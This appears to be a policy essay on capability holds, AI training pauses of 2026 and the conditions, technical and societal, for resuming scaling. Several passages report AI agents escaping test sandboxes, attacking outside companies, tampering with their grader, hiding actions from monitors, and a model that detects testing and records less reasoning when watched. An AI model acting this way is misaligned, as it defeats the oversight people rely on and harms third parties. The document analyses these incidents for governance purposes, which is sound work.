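# Societal, governance and defensive readiness as conditions for resuming AI scaling

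## Capability holds and what ends them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts until the model gives useful output. This process, called training, has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed.

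Scaling means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power, more data and better methods. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), each major model in the first half of the 2020s was trained on orders of magnitude more data than the one before it, and the gains came so regularly that researchers spoke of scaling laws. But larger training runs are only part of scaling. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computing power to pretrain than its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. So a cap on the size of training runs would not by itself limit what models can do.

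A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability level reached so far. Alignment is the work of making such a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. If developers cannot yet show that the next generation of frontier models will be aligned, one response is a capability hold, which is a deliberate, temporary cap on the capability of frontier models while people keep using them, including for safety research. The hope is that there is a range of capability in which models are strong enough to speed up safety research but still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

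Some evidence supports the first half of that hope. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a team of Claude agents (models that act through software tools) the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so it supports little beyond a claim about well-specified research tasks.

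The second half looks weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. It is not known how wide the middle zone is or whether the models of late 2026 are still in it.

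### Holds, pauses, slowdowns and bans

Under a capability hold, a developer may keep training and repairing models as long as none exceeds the set level, whereas a full pause stops all training of frontier models, usually for a fixed period. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in a letter signed by more than 1,000 researchers and executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

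A slowdown lowers the rate of improvement without putting any level of capability off limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up." Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. A ban forbids the work, either permanently or until someone meets the terms for lifting it.

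In practice these labels overlap. The November essay also proposes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security," in a passage that WSOC-TV quoted. For a developer at such a threshold, this would be a capability hold, whatever Amodei calls it. OpenAI's same-day proposal to limit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has a similar structure, with reliable monitoring as the first test, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

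### Exit conditions and two kinds of readiness

An exit condition states what must be true before anyone relaxes or ends a hold. A date doesn't qualify, because a six-month pause ends after six months whether or not anything has improved. A general purpose, such as giving safety research time to catch up, doesn't qualify either, because nobody could tell from it when the hold should end. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." Who adjudicates deserves as much attention as the condition itself, because even a precise condition is worth little if the party that wants to resume also decides whether it may.

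Exit conditions can concern technical or societal readiness. Technical readiness is evidence that developers can align, monitor and secure the next, stronger models. Societal readiness is the ability of governments, defenses and institutions outside the developers to cope with those models. OpenAI uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its "AGI Readiness" team advised on both the company's and the world's capacity to handle stronger AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* (2024). Miles Brundage, the senior advisor who left at the same time, wrote that no frontier developer was ready "and the world is also not ready."

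Brundage's definition of readiness, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024) reproduced, covered the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready at the relevant time. An exit condition for a hold would require institutions to be ready before scaling resumes, but someone who believes they are on track may see no need to wait.

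One kind of readiness can exist without the other. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them. A developer could align and guard its next model perfectly and still release it into a world where hospitals and power companies run software with known holes.

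Societal readiness has four main parts. International agreement means the states able to build stronger systems have agreed on the terms under which anyone may build them and can check each other's compliance. Government capacity means public authorities have the staff, access and legal powers to examine stronger systems and stop unsafe ones. Defensive readiness means the people who run computer networks and protect public health can prevent or contain the cyber and biological attacks that stronger models would make easier. Distributed power means courts, legislatures, voters and rival organizations can still hold to account whoever controls the strongest systems.

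### What ended the pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026, so there is a small record of what it took to start again. OpenAI announced the first stop on August 18. After the Hugging Face attack, it had shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it hardened its research environments and widened its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer and restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

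The conditions in the August post vary in precision. Those for single workloads were concrete. Staff had to move each workload into a more isolated environment before it could run again, starting with safety and alignment work. Under the new monitoring, staff were expected to halt an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. For the largest run, which mattered most for capability, OpenAI said only that it wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding," without specifying how much evidence would be enough.

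The second stop came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models and would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

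During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. In a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026), the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A test like this is a better basis for resuming training than a deadline. But that wording doesn't rule out routes that take some effort, and OpenAI chose the wording, ran the test and interpreted the result itself.

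Outside reviewers had only a limited role. On October 22, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

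Anthropic's case differs because no incident prompted it. Amodei disclosed on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time," according to the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic used the time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights against theft, and moved dozens of employees to this work, with over 100 more to follow. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" in January.

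This is neither a full pause nor a hold, despite the title of StanislavKrym's post. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and development internally, as Mynavi News reported, and it released new versions of its top models on November 9. A companion measure is closer to a hold. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work.

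The blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The post conceded that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine. The objection that Anthropic alone decides is harder to answer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a related one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he found no explanation of how Amodei, who promised to stop if safe development ever proved impossible, would know that it was.

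In all of these cases the condition for resuming concerned the company's own safety and security, and the company itself judged whether it had been met. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its training wait for a law, a treaty or better defenses elsewhere, even though Amodei called for legislation in the essay that announced the delay. The outside conditions Anthropic has set concern its competitors. Earlier in 2026 it loosened a 2023 pledge to halt dangerous work, saying that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and in June it said that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The reason is commercial. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common standards. A company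 in that position can more easily wait for repairs it controls than for legislation it doesn't.

### Conditions from outside the companies

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by prominent AI scientists, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders, among others, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Lord Hunt, 2026) paraphrases the statement as saying that the work should stop until there is scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, with strong public buy-in.

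The scientific condition concerns technical readiness, but a wider community of researchers, rather than the developer, judges whether it has been met. Public buy-in is a condition on society, but it requires consent rather than capacity, since a public could approve of superintelligence while its hospitals remained highly vulnerable to attack. Neither condition has a measure. Hunt's account does not specify how large a majority of scientists makes a consensus, or who would declare one. That vagueness matters less in a ban, whose supporters are content for it to last, than it would in a hold that is supposed to end.

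Anthropic's June 2026 post drew a sharper version of the same criticism. The company had argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems at the National University of Singapore, replied in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention* (2026) that the company had described a pause but not the criteria for ending it. He asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well researchers would need to understand the inner workings of models, and what governance would have to exist, "verified by whom." He argued that a pause without answers to these questions is merely a deferral.

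This is somewhat unfair to the June post, which asked for the option to pause rather than an immediate pause, admitted that the terms were missing, and promised discussions to work on them. Still, Anthropic had given letting societal structures catch up as a reason to stop, but hadn't said how to tell when they had. By November, its condition for its own training run was that Anthropic itself be satisfied.

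Policymakers, analysts and regulators already use AI in their daily work, and Hahn worried that this may be weakening the judgment they would need to govern stronger systems. A hold would leave current models in use, so some institutions could be less ready at the end of it than at the start.

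## Why solved alignment might not be enough to resume

Suppose developers can show that their next models will do what they intend, that their monitoring works and that nobody can steal the weights. Technical readiness is then complete. Someone could still argue for keeping a capability hold in place, on four premises:

1. A model that obeys its operator can still do great harm, because the operator may misuse it, start a conflict with it or use it to gain unaccountable power.
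2. A hold gives the world time to reduce these dangers.
3. The world will not use that time well unless resumption depends on it.
4. Waiting prevents more harm than it causes.

If all four premises are true, resumption should wait for societal readiness too. The parts of this argument are scattered across the essays and policy proposals of 2026, and several writers accept something like the first two premises without going on to the third.

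### Harm from an obedient model

Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* summarizes a small example of misuse reported by The Washington Post. A militant group in northern Yemen was writing software to steer its rockets and missiles, and it turned to Claude for help with the code. The model refused much of what the group asked, but some requests got through, and after a guided rocket failed in a test, the group went back to Claude to find out why. They never got a working weapon. This misuse didn't require a disobedient model, because Claude was doing what coding tools are meant to do when it helped with the requests that got through.

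The operator can also be a government. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) imagines a fully automated drone army that would carry out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. The claim that aligned AI could still lead to conflict is more speculative. A state that expects a rival's obedient models to give that rival a decisive military lead has some reason to act before the models arrive, even if they are well aligned.

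The best objection is that this argument defines alignment too narrowly. A properly aligned model would refuse to help with a rocket program or a coup, so misuse is a technical problem that developers would have solved if they had solved alignment. Amodei leans this way in his November essay. He wrote that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, and that well-built models are likely to be among the best defenses against badly built ones.

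A developer's safeguards protect only the copies of a model that it controls. Someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are published for anyone to run and alter. Refusals also don't help when the danger comes from whoever decides what the model refuses. Better alignment would therefore probably cut misuse through the developer's own service a good deal, but do much less about these other risks. The premise that solved alignment might not be enough still holds, and OpenAI accepts a version of it. The company wrote in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control."

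### What the time is for

In September Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote that in 2023 nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The 2026 models show the behavior that worries researchers, and he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

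Most of the uses the Anthropic co-founder had in mind are technical. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better day-to-day operations at the companies, alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). For society, he mentioned a say in how people use AI and time for public deliberation.

*Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which Amodei's company Anthropic published in June, makes a stronger case for using the time to prepare society. It observes that the most important defenses, such as disease surveillance, emergency stocks and stronger infrastructure, take years of work and that nobody can improvise them once a crisis has begun. This supports the premise that society needs time to prepare, but it also means that a hold for that purpose has to be long. An 11-day pause or a six-week delay is too short for almost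 all of these defenses, and even Amodei's year or two would cover only the quicker ones.

One objection to this premise is that the dangers continue to develop during a hold, as people keep misusing current models and developers outside the hold catch up. Defenders also go without the stronger models that might help them most. Anthropic's recommendations include AI-assisted patching and AI-accelerated development of vaccines and treatments, and both would presumably go faster with better models.

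A hold on scaling leaves current models in use, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that businesses and researchers have barely begun to exploit them. In many places the shortage is of people and procedures rather than better models. Mythos Preview found flaws faster than anyone could patch them. A model that found even more flaws would not have helped much, although one that wrote and tested reliable patches might have.

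The point about developers outside the hold is harder to answer. If they keep scaling, developers inside it gain no time and lose their lead. The second premise is therefore true only if the hold binds everyone near the frontier or ends before the others catch up.

### Whether resumption has to depend on it

People who want the world to prepare disagree over the third premise, and those who accept it would make scaling wait until the preparations are done. They start with the competitive pressure on AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours, each week that a company holds back, rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*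 describes how similar pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the option to buy time for security measures and stronger oversight, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for buying that time.

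This evidence is about developers, whereas the third premise is mainly about governments, utilities and hospitals. Developers can affect those institutions through their money and influence. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If such a company could not train its next model until water utilities had patched their control systems, it would have a strong reason to send engineers to help them. Without that condition, it would have little reason to do so.

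But the incentive may fall on the wrong party. A company can pay for engineers but cannot pass a law or ratify a treaty, and some of those who can might be happy for the hold to last. A politician who campaigns against AI could prolong it by doing nothing, and so could a government whose developers are behind. A supporter of the premise can reply by restricting the conditions to work that money and effort can finish without a hostile party's consent. That answers the objection for some of the conditions on computer security and public health, but not for international agreement.

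There is also some evidence that people will work on readiness even when scaling doesn't depend on it. In June, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals, when nothing was blocking the company's next model. The premise that a condition would increase effort has the least support of the three so far. The record shows that companies neglect safety work that would put them behind competitors, but not that governments would move faster if scaling couldn't resume until they acted.

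The fourth premise depends on how the attacks, wars and abuses of power that a better-prepared world would prevent or survive compare with the cures and economic growth that waiting would delay, along with any danger that the wait itself creates. Only the additional wait between technical readiness and societal readiness counts. If the defenses were finished before the alignment work, this condition would add no delay.

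### Exit condition, parallel duty or one factor among several

People who agree that readiness matters can still disagree about what should happen when it is missing. For example, a target might require operators of critical infrastructure to install urgent software patches within a week, and only half of them might meet it when developers are technically ready to resume scaling.

If the target is an exit condition, scaling stays on hold until the other half meet it. If it is a parallel duty, meaning a task that should be done during a hold but doesn't block resumption, scaling resumes and the government must still finish the work. If it is one factor in an overall judgment, an official or committee weighs the shortfall against everything else. Very strong evidence of alignment, or a rival's progress, might then outweigh slow patching.

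These roles depend on different parts of the argument. A parallel duty requires little more than the first two premises, since anyone who believes that the danger is real and that time helps has reason to start building defenses. An exit condition also requires the third and fourth premises. An overall judgment requires the first two and a trustworthy judge, but a judge under commercial or political pressure can always find something to outweigh a shortfall in readiness.

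Anthropic's June framework is the clearest example of readiness as a parallel duty, although the company wrote it for ordinary regulation, not for a hold. The first of its two parts would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and admit independent evaluators.

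The second part is a program of public investment, in which governments, industry and civil society would make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Anthropic argued for pursuing it alongside the developer obligations because no actor can build this resilience alone and because many of the measures are worth having however AI develops. The biological measures, for example, also protect against natural outbreaks and conventional bioterrorism.

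The second part is a parallel duty because it is separate from the power to stop a model. In Anthropic's sketch of that power, a government agency could act if a developer had not completed or published the required documents and evaluations, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment found that the model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. These grounds do not include an unfinished stockpile or an unpatched power grid. In practice, the fourth ground might cover some of these gaps, since the risk of catastrophe from a hacking model depends on how well the likely targets have defended themselves. But no developer would have to stop merely because Congress had not funded the second part.

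A parallel duty is attractive because nobody can use it to block AI indefinitely. The duty is weak, though, because those responsible face little penalty if the work goes undone. Developers that skip their evaluations would face fines that rise with their worldwide revenue, while a government that neglected its stockpiles would face nothing comparable.

The approach also suits people who are unsure whether a hold would ever be justified, such as Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Their *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* takes seriously the benefits that slower progress would postpone. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with others, proposes building resilience and government expertise now, and separately defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives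 to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The recommendations are limited to measures that have few downsides, or are worthwhile anyway, if the danger turns out to be small. An exit condition could not pass that test, because if the danger is small, it postpones the benefits of AI for little gain in safety.

### Training or release

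Another objection is that defenses should be in place before a model is widely released, but training need not wait for them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, compares AI models to drugs. Laboratories constantly develop compounds that could hurt people, and the public is protected because each drug must pass safety tests before it goes to pharmacies. On this view, developers should keep developing more capable models and take more care over when to make them widely available. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, expressed a similar view in September. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

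This is a good objection when the concern is misuse by ordinary customers. Criminals cannot use a model that is not for sale, and the developer can meanwhile give defenders access to it. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." A hold on training would set a developer back further and would leave defenders without the model too.

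The comparison with drugs starts to fail when we consider theft. Someone who steals a sample of an experimental compound still has to learn how to manufacture it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can immediately copy it and run it on rented computers. Anthropic's framework treats weights as a target for sophisticated state actors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is reassuring about the company's effort, but less so about how secure its systems were beforehand. Developers are responsible for preventing theft, so the risk of theft by itself mostly supports a stricter technical condition on training. It supports a societal condition only to the extent that no developer can promise perfect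 security, since outside defenses would then have to be in place before the weights exist.

A check before release also doesn't restrict how a developer uses a model internally. The developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and Amodei believes this is the main reason AI has advanced so much faster since the summer of 2026. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing this period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Withholding a model from the public can even make one danger worse, because the company and any government with access to the model then have an ability that nobody outside can match or examine.

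The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the hardest case for the objection, because the agents had not been released to anyone. Once out of OpenAI's test, they attacked targets that nobody had given them and that had nothing to do with the task, and they tried to break into the system that was grading them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is a chief executive and was arguing for a policy when he made that forecast,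 but even if it is wrong, an unreleased model had already harmed an outside company. Digital Trends notes that Claude also broke out of a supposedly sealed test and got into the systems of three real companies.

A technical condition would largely have covered these failures of alignment and containment. But the victims were outside the developers' organizations, and how much damage such agents can do depends partly on whether outsiders can detect and stop them. Anthropic admits that plans for societal resilience are least mature in this area. It could name only promising directions, such as the capacity to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control and the infrastructure to shut them down.

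In June, Amodei wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a model's release. By November, he wanted companies to assess the risks before starting to train a new frontier model and before using it internally. Authorities would be able to stop the training and internal use as well as the release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The Hugging Face attack happened between these two proposals, and in September he cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

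There is also a practical reason not to rely entirely on a final check: by then the developer has paid for a valuable model and has a strong incentive to release it. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers found before the release of OpenAI's Astra that the model could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

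The objection therefore holds for some defenses but not others. Protection against mass misuse by customers can reasonably be a condition for releasing a model. A hold on training has to be justified by dangers that arise before release, so fewer societal conditions fit it. These are that outside defenders can contain an escaped or stolen model, and that public authorities can see what companies do with models they have not released.

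### Who asks for what

The governments with the most influence over any hold have shown little interest in one. President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook," and the state newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An exit condition is of no use to governments that don't want to stop or to lawmakers who want a permanent ban.

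Most of those in between ask for technical conditions only. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier academic proposal by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Amodei also belongs here, though he rejects the word "pause". In September he proposed embedding independent evaluators in each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would need an exemption from US antitrust law. For the third, he suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compared to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and placed at the very edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

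His November essay turned part of this into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing with power to block, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Each concerns what developers do or what an authority may do to them. Agreement with China would extend the slowdown to more countries, but he doesn't make it a condition for further progress, and he wrote that the three steps need not come strictly in order.

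His position is less clear if such an agreement existed. A verified agreement binding every relevant party would address his worry that authoritarian states might build AI first, but not his other two reasons for rejecting a pause, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would support a pause on those terms and suspected he would not. The answer matters for societal conditions because someone who objects only to stopping alone could accept such conditions under a treaty, while someone who thinks the benefits are worth the risk once the technical work is done could not.

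On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published the company's proposal, which takes society into account slightly more than the essay does. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could change as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases "and as human capabilities grow." A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the test at the first threshold would be whether people can monitor the model.

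The monitoring test is technical. The societal part is the reference to human capabilities, which OpenAI doesn't define. If the term means how well individuals can think and work with the help of AI tools, it doesn't cover whether hospitals can survive a cyberattack. If it includes the abilities of governments and other institutions, it comes close to societal readiness. OpenAI did not propose a way to measure human capabilities. It called how far AI should exceed human intelligence a question that "society must answer," but did not suggest how society would do so. It also has not said who would make the overall judgment in which human capabilities are a factor.

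## International agreement as a condition

An international agreement can impose a capability hold by keeping every party below a set level. A successor agreement would settle which stronger systems anyone may build after the hold, how quickly, under whose inspection, and what happens to a state that cheats. Only a successor agreement makes sense as a condition for ending the hold, because any agreement that imposed it has existed since the hold began.

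### An apparent circle

If the United States and China can enforce a hold together, they have already shown that they can agree on limits, inspect each other's data centers and punish cheating, so the hold would seem to satisfy the condition of international agreement as soon as it begins. Without these abilities, the two countries would have no joint hold to lift.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, shows how far this objection applies. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, somewhat less than the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had checked that the code used approved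 techniques and had given written permission. The ban therefore already includes a small version of the system that a successor agreement would use to permit training runs. The inspectors, chip registers and habit of working together would all be useful when the parties decided to allow larger runs.

A successor agreement would still lack much of what it needs, though. To enforce a ban on large runs, inspectors have to establish that none is taking place, and if they are unsure, they can have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) rely on that fallback in *How to Catch a GPU* when they judge that inspectors could control known data centers. A successor agreement is meant to allow large runs, so its inspectors couldn't resolve every doubt by having the chips switched off. They would have to confirm that a run was the one the developer had declared, and that the finished model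 had passed tests both sides accepted.

In a successor agreement, states also have to decide who may advance and by how much, whereas a hold requires each state to give up the chance to pull ahead. Because those decisions affect which states will be stronger in ten years, two governments could agree to a hold and never agree on its successor.

The circle doesn't arise if the hold rests on one country's law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could make companies use all their computing power for inference (running existing models) as a stopgap until it has measures that allow training to resume. A treaty would then be a new achievement, but waiting for one could defeat the purpose of the hold. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, whereas START, the 1991 US-Soviet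 treaty on nuclear arms, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. A successor agreement is therefore a sensible exit condition only for a hold that already binds the main rivals.

### Lifting a hold with nothing in its place

Suppose two states have kept their developers at the same capability level for three years. Researchers then produce good evidence that the next generation of models will be aligned, and the hold ends with no agreement to replace it. Each government can let its developers scale carefully, with long testing between generations, or let them rush.

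We can put rough values on the outcomes. If both states are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 2, since accidents become more likely and neither gains a lead. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. State A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B is careful and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if A knew for certain that B was being careful, it would still do better by rushing. A successor agreement would have to penalize a state that rushed by more than 1.

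A government that is frightened enough of losing control of its own AI might value rushing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to be careful if the other state is careful, and to rush if the other rushes. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, while rushing is worth 2 whatever B does. So A should be careful whenever *p* is above one half. In this version, verification can provide most of what is needed to make A careful, because it raises *p*.

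States that have agreed to a hold probably fear the dangers of rushing, or they wouldn't have agreed. But good news about alignment makes rushing look less dangerous, so the evidence that justifies lifting the hold may also put both governments back in the prisoner's dilemma. I think this is the best argument for a successor agreement even after the technical work has succeeded.

A hold can also make the restart more abrupt. If both states are at the same level, neither has a lead that would give it time to be cautious. They may also have bought many chips during the hold, and *AI Breakout Time* points out that an entity with more chips can move faster from one stage of capability to the next.

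Repeated dealings between states often deter cheating in trade, because a government that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. The deterrent is weaker if a few months' lead in AI would settle the contest for good, since the cheater might have no later dealings to worry about. Nobody knows whether a lead would be that decisive, but a government's fear that it would be is enough to weaken the deterrent.

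### How the MIRI draft would end

The articles of the MIRI draft don't state what would end the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss this in the accompanying paper, where they offer several possible conditions and leave the details open to debate:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
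- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

They add that world leaders may also want to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse. The alignment conditions concern technical readiness, and most of the others concern societal readiness. Their main reason for wanting a halt is fear of misaligned AI, but they argue that even if someone solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably need years or longer to address the other problems.

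An appendix sketches six stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. Governments impose the halt in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and social problems and sets up joint arrangements to protect critical infrastructure. The sixth stage is building superintelligence safely. The appendix gives no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth.

The articles do contain a procedure for changing the agreement, which has unlimited duration. Its parties hold a review conference every three years, and amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. A technical body can propose new limits on training, and its head can change the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk, but either country can veto a lasting change. In effect, the halt ends when both countries want it to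 end. Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it would also let a government that benefited from the halt prolong it after the evidence changed.

A state that wanted to withdraw from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or permanently disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with anything from sanctions to military strikes. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice, since sanctions didn't stop North Korea from continuing its nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

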